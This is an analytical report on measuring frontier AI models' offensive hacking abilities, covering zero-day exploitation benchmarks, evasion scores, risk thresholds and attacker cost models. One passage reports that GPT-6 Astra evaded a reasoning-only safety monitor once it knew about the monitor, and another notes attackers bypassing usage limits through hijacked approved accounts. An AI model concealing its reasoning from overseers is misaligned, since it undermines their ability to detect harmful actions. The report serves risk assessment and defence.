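AISI's ranges test what a model does inside a network, but the zero-days an APT uses come from research done long before an attack. OpenAI tested this kind of research before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and concluded that the model could do it against well-protected software without human help. Irregular also tested Astra and scored its evasion separately. Astra was far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly any better at evasion.

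### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI warned in December 2025 that upcoming models might reach High. Such models could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits. OpenAI's models had just gone from solving 27% of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) to solving 76% in three months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and by September it had retired its CTFs because they were saturated.

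OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

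The zero-day condition matches one of an APT's bottlenecks quite closely. The condition about whole attacks is relevant to both kinds of attacker, because someone who only has to state a goal needs little skill, and hardened targets mostly concern APTs. Neither condition includes stealth or persistence, so a model could reach Critical even if a competent security team would notice its attacks within minutes.

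On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI made Astra the first model it had placed at that level. It did not specify which condition for the level Astra met, but its summary of the model's abilities closely follows the condition about zero-days, and most of its evidence concerns flaws in individual programs.

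The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is broader than the threshold. It covers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and it includes the possibility that Astra makes it easier to "sustain an intrusion". None of the card's cyber tests measures this kind of persistence.

### Known and unknown flaws

An exploit for a known flaw works only on systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. A zero-day exploit also works on fully updated systems, but the attacker must first find a flaw without knowing whether one exists.

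Low-skill attackers can choose unpatched targets, so they gain most from help with known flaws, while APTs gain most from help with finding unknown ones. Self-spreading malware is an exception, because one zero-day in a widely used program could give even a small group a huge number of victims. OpenAI lists this among its scenarios for catastrophic harm.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a short description of each flaw, V8's source code and the fix, but no example of an attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its own choice. OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw, so one success is enough for full credit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to The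 Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

OpenAI suspected that the models had seen information about the flaws in training (contamination), which would have inflated these scores. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. This result would still be useful to an attacker whose target had both flaws, but it depended on memory, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would handle a new flaw.

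OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both more than 60 percentage points lower than on the original set. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes these scores as rates of running code, which suggests they exclude partial credit.

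The newer set also separates the models better. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original set, where Astra reached the maximum, and 3.4 times as high on the newer one. The 3.4 ratio is imprecise because the newer set has only 20 flaws, but it is probably a better guide to the difference between the models.

OpenAI ran several other tests. The table uses noze's figures for ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, and OpenAI's own for Sandbox Bench.

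| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original set | Exploit a known flaw | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer set | Exploit a known flaw | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find a flaw and trigger it | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find a flaw and exploit it | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The 183 flaws in SEC-bench Pro were already on record and the model only has to trigger them, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find unknown flaws. Sandbox Bench is closer to the problem an APT faces. It has 22 targets, modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, the largest relative gain in the table. However, the sample is small, and OpenAI gave the models the source code, which an attacker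 may not have.

Another benchmark, SRE-Bench, requires models to work out what programs do without their source code. Astra solved 88.0% of its challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This partly answers Bengio and colleagues' concern about tests that supply source code, although a model that understands a program may still fail to find its flaws.

### Experts who were not allowed to help

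OpenAI's strongest evidence came from two long tests, one on a widely used browser and the other on the core of a widely used operating system. The company's security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access. It could also run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

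In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI told Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. An attack like this is useful only to someone who already has access to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model combined several flaws, but according to the system card released two days later, it used one. Either way, Astra turned at least one unknown flaw into a working exploit.

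These results are much more relevant to APTs than a score on known flaws is. A state group can spend 41 hours on a browser, and one working attack may let it into many networks until the browser's maker learns of the flaw. But OpenAI did not report how often Astra failed, what the runs cost, or how GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same targets. The two successes show that Astra can do this research without human guidance, but not how reliably.

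Keeping the experts from helping Astra suited a threshold about working without human intervention. But the tests probably understate what an APT's specialists could achieve by guiding Astra, and they leave unmeasured how much a model helps experts.

For a low-skill attacker, the more important result is that Astra needed so little guidance. In principle, someone who could set up the same environment could get a zero-day without understanding it, but OpenAI's safeguards make this difficult. In one OpenAI test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write example exploits from ordinary users, and 92% from customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. A state may be able to get around the limits on ordinary users by taking over an approved customer's account, a danger that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

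### Irregular's test on real systems

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on three sets of challenges, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Outsiders cannot repeat it because many of the challenges are private. But Irregular published results that show where Astra failed as well as where it improved.

FrontierCyber tests how well models can attack current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular sets a checkable goal for each challenge but doesn't plant a flaw or prepare an attack route. It sorts the 226 challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

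| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 38% | 15% |

The predictions don't closely match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Irregular had warned that different things may be difficult for people and for models, and FrontierCyber seems to be an example. Astra's 39% on hard challenges therefore doesn't show that it has the general ability of an expert who could solve them.

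The Elite group had only seven challenges. If they are typical of elite problems, failing all seven is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 41%. Astra's score of zero therefore shows that it does not reliably solve such problems, but does not rule out that it could solve some of them.

Some challenges require a model to find a new flaw and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setting, so the total of 86 is not a count of zero-days either. Irregular does not give the number of each type. It does report that Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone.

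Irregular also estimated that each success across the three suites cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Lower costs help both a criminal who has to pay for each attempt and a state that wants to search hundreds of programs at once, though the state could more easily have paid the old price.

### Whole attacks and single skills

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents and builds new networks for them, with simulated employees whom the model may have to deceive. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six.

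Irregular designed CyScenarioBench mainly with low-skill attackers in mind. Irregular expects people with minimal knowledge to depend on models for planning and troubleshooting, junior practitioners and experts to use them to work faster, and state teams to use them to operate at a larger scale. The doubled score is therefore a warning about low-skill attackers, especially those who can let an agent do everything. But the models worked alone, so the score does not directly measure how much they would help a novice.

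The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks that each test a single skill. Irregular divides them into three areas and reports the average success rate in each.

| Area | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
| Evasion | 52% | 51% |

The simple average of the three scores rose from 77% to 84%, but almost all of the increase came from the two areas other than avoiding detection. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that Astra was moderately better at hacking, and might wrongly assume that it was also moderately better at avoiding detection. A model that scored 84% in each area would have the same average but would be much better than Astra at avoiding detection.

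The scores in the other two areas can't rise any further, so only a higher evasion score could raise the average, even if future models became much better at finding zero-days. FrontierCyber could still measure that progress, because Astra failed most of its challenges.

### How much the evasion score can show

Irregular does not report how many of the 22 tasks test evasion, but its other figures imply at least five. Astra solved 20 tasks at least once and scored 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both test evasion. With fewer than five evasion tasks, those two zeros would keep its evasion average at or below 50%, and the reported average is 52%.

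Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are seven evasion tasks, about a third of the total, and that Irregular ran each ten times. Astra would have succeeded in about 73% of its attempts at the other five tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol's results had a similar pattern, the one-point difference between the models would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. Astra could be noticeably better or worse at evasion than its predecessor without the test showing it.

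That margin covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. If one of the seven tasks went from never solved to always solved, the score would rise by 14 points, about as much as the exploitation score rose between the two models. Seven tasks also can't represent the many ways an attacker might be noticed, from automatic alerts to a suspicious administrator.

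Refusals are another possible explanation. Astra refuses harmful requests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it refused some evasion tasks, its evasion score would understate its ability. Irregular does not report how many attempts ended in refusal. Astra's perfect scores in the other two areas make this explanation less likely, unless it refuses evasion tasks more often than tasks in those areas.

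Exploitation scores rose sharply on FrontierCyber and Sandbox Bench as well as on the Atomic Challenges, which strengthens the case that exploitation has improved faster than evasion. However, the claim that evasion stayed the same is based on only one small set of tasks and two models from one company. In Google DeepMind's test, by contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored much higher in operational security than in exploitation. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but they suggest that skill in one area doesn't reliably predict skill in the other.

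A plausible reason for exploitation to improve faster than stealth is that a model can test an exploit on its own copy of a program thousands of times and see immediately whether it worked. An intruder often gets no sign that a defender has noticed something, so there is less to learn from. This may apply both during training and while the model works on a task, but neither company has tested the explanation.

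CyScenarioBench's networks include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Astra succeeded there more than twice as often as its predecessor, although its evasion score was no higher. Detection may rarely have decided the outcome, or better planning may have made up for it. Irregular doesn't separately report how often the models were detected, so we can't tell which.

### Which attacker needs the model to be stealthy?

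An APT can use a model to search for zero-days in private and then leave the intrusion to its own operators, who already know how to avoid detection. Astra's lack of progress in evasion would therefore hardly reduce its value in the search, though the model offers little new help with the next bottleneck, staying undetected after getting in.

A low-skill attacker who lets a model run a whole attack on a well-defended network depends on the model's stealth as well as its exploits. The model might get in with a zero-day and then be detected, and the attacker would not know how to prevent that. Weak evasion may therefore be one of the main reasons a novice with an agent can't operate like an APT.

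Scores for finding unknown flaws are the better guide to how much a model helps an APT break in. Evasion scores show how much the model might help an APT hide, and whether it could give other people an ability to hide that they now lack. Neither score shows whether anyone could keep access for months.

The Astra system card has other results on avoiding detection, but they concern OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that had access only to the model's written reasoning missed many of the successful attacks when Astra had information about the monitor. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught all of them.

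A company defending its network sees an intruder's actions but not the reasoning behind them, so the monitor with access to both is the closer comparison. It is still a loose one, because OpenAI's monitor tracks one model's activity directly, while a security team has to pick out an intruder among thousands of ordinary events. Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals, but this does not show that it is better at hiding in someone else's network.

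### What "hardened" means

OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The two companies tested different things and neither defines "hardened" precisely, so these statements may not contradict each other.

The conditions probably explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had web access and up to 64 assistants, and it worked on the browser for 41 hours. Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet and did not publish its time limits. Irregular also spread its effort over 226 challenges, while OpenAI concentrated on two targets. A model that succeeds after a long, expensive search might well fail when it has less time.

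The targets may also have had different protections. When Astra exploited a browser in FrontierCyber, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, and it warned that a complete attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. Astra found a way out in OpenAI's test. Irregular presumably would not describe a browser as fully hardened with its sandbox off, but it does not say whether any of its targets resembled OpenAI's official browser release.

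OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" inconsistently. It calls the engine in ExploitBench hardened, but adds that the test does not use a complete browser. Astra's first browser success was against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours for the official release. Such details can make a real difference, and even experts can overlook them.

The word "hardened" can also describe a single program or a whole organisation. A fully updated browser is a difficult target, but a ministry that uses it may also have separate networks, restricted accounts and a security team. An APT may have to get past all of these defences, so breaking into the browser is often only the first step. AISI called the network in Zero Energy hardened, but nobody was monitoring it.

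The two sets of results are therefore compatible. OpenAI's results show that Astra can sometimes break into well-protected software given enough time and resources, while Irregular's suggest that it cannot do so regularly across the hardest targets. OpenAI's results are probably more important for an APT that needs only one way in. Irregular's success rates are more useful to an organisation that wants to know how often such an attack would succeed, although they do not include the effect of human defenders.

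Whether Astra meets the Critical threshold depends partly on the word "many" in the condition about zero-days. OpenAI described two hardened targets in detail, and Irregular's zero-days add several products that may not be fully hardened. These results fall short of a demonstration across many critical systems. It was still reasonable for OpenAI to apply its strictest safeguards, because waiting for proof against dozens of systems would have left a very capable model with weaker safeguards.

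### Later models

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about six points more than Astra.

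The Firefox result is stronger evidence about the supply of zero-days than Astra's single browser attack. Earlier AI models had already searched Firefox, and Mozilla had strengthened it in response. But an attacker may need several flaws to get past a browser's defences and take over a computer, and Mozilla has fixed many of the 81 flaws. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and initially offered it only to selected, approved customers.

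OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger thezvi, reports that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, though AISI placed the new model at the frontier. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra. The measured gap between the two models can therefore vary widely depending on the tests used.

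The commentary does not give a separate evasion score for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lack of improvement applies to all of Irregular's suites, evasion has stayed at about 50% through three successive models. thezvi also suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. A higher level would help distinguish future models, but if it again covered only exploits and hardened targets, it would not measure whether those models had learned to stay hidden.

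## From attack steps to an estimate for each attacker

Astra's average score hid how little its evasion had improved. An analyst can avoid this problem by starting with the attack instead of the test. The analyst lists the steps, finds the ones that hold a given attacker back, and works out how much a model's result at each step should change the estimate of danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of work, advising developers to write threat scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and to look for bottlenecks where a model could help.

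### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical cyber attacks as AI models improve.

The researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks, along with Google's and Mandiant's records of real incidents. From these they chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of attacking websites (through their databases and through malicious scripts in their pages).

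The cases show where attackers wanted help, but they didn't necessarily get it. Some wanted help looking up published flaws, adding encryption to existing malware or sorting through large stores of documents. At least part of the data came from Gemini accounts that Google had linked to known APTs in more than 20 countries. A petty criminal whose account attracted no attention would be missing from that source. The seven kinds of attack don't correspond to types of attacker, since both low-skill attackers and APTs can send phishing emails.

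### What each phase costs, and for whom

To find the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of work and any direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks. These included Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

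| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks.

These costs are for one standard attacker, who is neither a novice nor an APT. The experts assumed that a Google cyber expert of median skill would carry out every attack without AI. This made the estimates comparable, but a novice could not do most of the work without buying a finished tool, and an APT may already have the tools from an earlier operation. The experts also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need in each phase. Those estimates could have become a second set of costs,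 but the published averages are for the standard attacker.

The choice of attacks points more towards APTs. Rodriguez and colleagues selected cases that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. The survey did not include small-scale crime, where low-skill attackers usually operate.

Measuring effort in days of work also understates how much stealth and persistence matter to an APT. Installation accounts for only 3% of the days, and stealth has no phase of its own. Because the estimate covers only the labour needed to repeat a successful attack, it leaves out what an APT loses if defenders discover it.

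### From a test result to a change in cost

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four ways to measure how much a model reduces the cost of a phase: how much time it saves, how often it succeeds, how much less the user needs to know, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They wanted to combine these into a "cost differential score" for each model. In March 2025 they reported success rates and a chart of possible cost reductions by phase, but gave no formula for the combined score.

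The 50 challenges came from Irregular's private library, and each tested at least one skill needed at a bottleneck. Some required the model to exploit a single machine or service, others to evade security software, and others to reach a goal in a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

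The model's success rate was highest in operational security, at 40%, compared with 6% in exploitation. The success rates are consistent with 6 of 15 challenges solved in operational security, 3 of 10 in malware development, 1 of 9 in reconnaissance and 1 of 16 in exploitation, which add up to the 11 that the model solved. If those counts are right, one more success in exploitation and one fewer in operational security would have narrowed the gap to 33% against 13%.

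A simple calculation could turn such results into a change in cost. Suppose that a model saves a share of each phase's cost equal to its success rate in the matching skill, a large simplification that Rodriguez and colleagues do not make. The model would then save about 11% of an attack's total cost in malware development (0.30 × 36%), about 2% in reconnaissance and less than 1% in exploitation. It would save about 4% through operational security, which Rodriguez and colleagues consider mainly relevant to installation and to command and control, which together make up just under 10% of the cost. The whole attack would cost about 17% less, and operational security, the model's best skill, would provide less than a quarter of the saving.

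The result would differ for a hypothetical APT that spends 10% of its budget on tools and 40% on operational security (staying hidden and keeping access). Given the same test results, AI would save it 3% of its budget on tools and 16% on operational security. One set of tests can therefore inform estimates for both kinds of attacker, but only if each estimate uses that attacker's own costs.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, but the 2025 scores are out of date because later models are far better at exploitation. They also interpreted the operational security score as moderate help in keeping access undetected. That overstates the result, because a challenge limited to 30 commands can't show whether a model would keep its access for weeks.

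### Thresholds as probabilities

Cost can also define a capability threshold. Magic, which develops coding models, set one threshold at the point where a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth. A model would meet another threshold if it gave someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure in three months with $1 million of computing. Magic therefore has separate criteria for two levels of skill, although someone with $1 million to spend on computing is not a typical low-skill attacker.

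In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the thresholds set by Magic and other companies. They found that these typically lack a specific threat model. They want numerical thresholds, so that developers can tell when a model is getting close to one, and propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks.

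A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The network specifies how probable each value of the second is for every value of the first. When evidence settles the value of one node, analysts can use the rules of probability to update the others. Jackson and colleagues would include nodes about the world as well as about the AI system, and would set the probabilities using benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse a model, and other evaluations. They illustrate the method with phishing and do not propose a single definitive threshold.

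An example with invented numbers shows how an update works. One node represents whether a model lets a novice take over a small, unmonitored network. Another represents whether the model can stay undetected in a monitored one. Before any tests, each has a 20% probability of being true.

The model then completes an undefended cyber range. Suppose this result has a 90% probability if the model can help the novice and 30% if it cannot. The probability that it can help the novice rises from 20% to 43%:

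0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The same result is much weaker evidence of stealth. If a stealthy model has a 90% chance of producing it and a model that isn't stealthy has a 75% chance, the probability at the stealth node rises only from 20% to 23%. Suppose the model then fails an evasion test that a stealthy model has a 30% chance of failing and other models have an 80% chance of failing. That probability then falls to about 10%.

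A developer could set a separate threshold for each node and use the same test as evidence for both. But to update on a result, the developer has to estimate how likely that result would be if the model had the ability and if it didn't, and few developers have the data to do this well.

Related tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the model also solved a set of CTFs, and the developer gave that result the same weight as the range result, the probability for the novice would rise from 43% to 69%. Much of that increase would be double counting if both results mainly reflected coding skill. Adding a node for coding skill, with arrows to both tests, would avoid the double counting, but someone would have to estimate that node's probabilities too.

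### Nine scenarios, from amateurs to state spies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues had already built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, led the project. On the operational capacity (OC) scale developed at RAND, the attackers range from OC1, an amateur, to OC5, the top cyber unit of a leading state.

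Each network estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In the scenario for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the estimate without AI is 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues based these numbers on industry surveys, government reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed them.

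They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had AI models of different ability, with no working safeguards. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent ability. BountyBench is a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A typical question was how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a particular step with a model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.

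Nine human experts answered these questions for the small-company ransomware scenario. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

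The simulated experts also estimated the small-company scenario. Their most likely number of criminal groups rises from 10 to 12 with the best models of late 2025, and to 18 with models that saturate both benchmarks. The chance that an attack succeeds, calculated by multiplying their most likely values for each step, rises from 6.4% to about 11%, and then to 14%. If attempts per group and damage per successful attack stayed the same, annual damage would rise from $102 million to roughly $210 million, and then to $400 million.

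That calculation ignores uncertainty. Murray and colleagues include it by sampling from the whole range of estimates. For late-2025 models, the middle 90% of the estimates for the number of groups runs from about 4 to 58. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

### The estimated uplift for each attacker

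Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the direction of the estimates is more useful than their size.

| Attacker | Scenarios | Estimated damage with late-2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing for payments | Increase, the largest of all relative to the baseline |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft; selling stolen access | Increase in both |
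| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small and large companies | Increase, except for ransomware against large companies |
| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of small and large electricity companies | Increase in both |
| OC5: a leading state's top unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Decrease |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an attacker's ability and the uplift, although the table seems to show that AI helps amateurs most and the most capable attackers least. They attribute the decrease for OC5 partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even if the most likely value rises. The experts also argued that current AI could mislead skilled operators or slow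 them down.

For example, suppose the most likely baseline number of attacks is 10, but a small chance of far more attacks brings the average to 20. A simulated expert then expects AI to raise the most likely number to 12 and gives a narrow range around it, so the new average is about 12. The model would show a 40% fall in attacks, although the expert expected a rise. The decrease for OC5 is therefore not good evidence that AI hinders state spies.

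The estimates for models that saturate both benchmarks are higher. In the scenario for large electricity companies, according to the simulated experts, late-2025 models could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but saturating models probably could. For OC5, saturation made little difference to the chance of success. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given in April 2026, so a model has already saturated one of the two benchmarks.

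The human experts' estimates also suggest that AI can change which attack step is the bottleneck. In those estimates, ransomware groups attacking small companies without AI had more trouble gaining higher permissions than moving through the network. With late-2025 models, moving through the network became the harder step. A test designed around the old bottleneck may therefore not measure the new one.

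Britain's NCSC judges each type of actor in words instead of numbers. Its May 2025 assessment, apparently the latest to do so, resembles SaferAI's estimates in expecting AI to help attackers at several levels of skill, though it expects novices to gain only "from a low base". The starting level matters when comparing multiples, because a fivefold increase in $10 million of damage adds $40 million, while a 10% increase in $1 billion adds $100 million.

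### Expert guesses and weak benchmarks

Most of the numbers in SaferAI's models are judgements about situations nobody has observed. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine volunteered. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled trials, but they point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with top state operators attacking espionage targets. Trials also can't test AI models that don't exist yet.

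In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien argues that experts would give better estimates if someone described the model and asked them how much damage to expect. Fabien's concern is that experts who agree on every narrow question might still disagree about the total, and the formula the organiser chose to combine their answers would hide that disagreement. The SaferAI authors reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones leave each expert imagining a different scenario. They cite older research that supports dividing up the question, but admit that combining the answers may undo the benefit of asking narrow questions. They hope to use both methods and compare the results.

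Estimating each step of an attack separately helps answer this report's question, even if the total is no more accurate. The separate estimates show whether the danger comes from more amateurs or from better zero-days, which a single estimate of damage doesn't, and other people can dispute each one.

The benchmarks are a more serious weakness. Neither measures social engineering, and Murray and colleagues used Cybench for the ransom negotiation step partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a criminal could encrypt the victim's files. They also left stealth out of some scenarios, or assumed it always succeeded, to avoid counting the chance of detection twice when other steps already included it. This is sensible, but it leaves those scenarios without a separate stealth estimate that an evasion test could update.

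Turning a score into a level of ability also loses information. The best agent on BountyBench found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, where 1 is the easiest. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. These were tasks 1 to 14, so their model treated the agent as able to solve all of those and nothing harder. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. It leaves out the skill tested by task 41, for example, which an attacker could have got from this agent.

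Saturation makes the problem worse, because once a model solves every Cybench task, further improvement can't change the estimates based on Cybench. SaferAI says it is adding cyber ranges, records of how models work, and incident data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, suggested measuring models directly against real zero-days. OpenAI and Irregular have since done this, and their results could replace some of the guesses about how APTs get in.

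### Steps that affect each other

SaferAI's method allows for some dependence between steps, because it estimates how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. But each step can only succeed or fail. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in but leaves identifying information behind. The model counts this as a success and can't account for how the mistake affects later steps.

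This matters much more for an APT than for a low-skill attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an APT gets into a network 60% of the time, and that half of these entries are quiet. It then stays hidden 50% of the time after a quiet entry and 10% after a noisy one, or 30% on average. Its overall chance of getting in and staying hidden is 18% (0.6 × 0.3). If an AI model made 80% of entries quiet without changing how many succeeded, the chance of staying hidden after entry would rise to 42% and the overall chance to 25%. An estimate based only on whether the attacker got in would show no uplift at that step. Adding separate states for quiet and noisy entry would capture the uplift, but experts would have to answer more questions.

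The four main quantities also affect each other. Fabien points out that profitable attacks attract more attackers, and that companies that lose too much money improve their defences. The SaferAI authors agree, and think the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are fixed. They know of statistical methods that could link the quantities, but these need further estimates, which might be poor enough to cancel out the benefit. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of small companies, but is less certain for the well-protected organisations that APTs attack.

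### Attackers who change their route

Cutting the cost of one step helps an attacker only if the attacker then uses a route that includes it. Suppose an APT can get into a ministry by phishing for $100,000 or with a zero-day for $300,000. If AI cuts the cost of the zero-day by 60%, to $120,000, the APT will still choose phishing and save nothing. If AI cuts it by 80%, to $60,000, the APT will switch and save $40,000. An estimate for zero-day attacks alone would show large savings in both cases. An APT might also pay extra for the zero-day because phishing is more likely to alert the target.

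A fixed basket of attacks would understate how much AI reduces attackers' costs, because it would keep counting expensive methods after attackers had abandoned them. Inflation statistics have a similar problem when shoppers switch to cheaper goods. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update the basket because they expect attackers to adapt. Murray and colleagues expect to revise or retire their scenarios, since criminals change their methods even without AI. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them.

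Updating either method requires evidence of what attackers are doing, which the tests cannot provide. When SaferAI published its summary, it had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents, and it described that comparison as an essential next step.

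## What observed attacks show about skill

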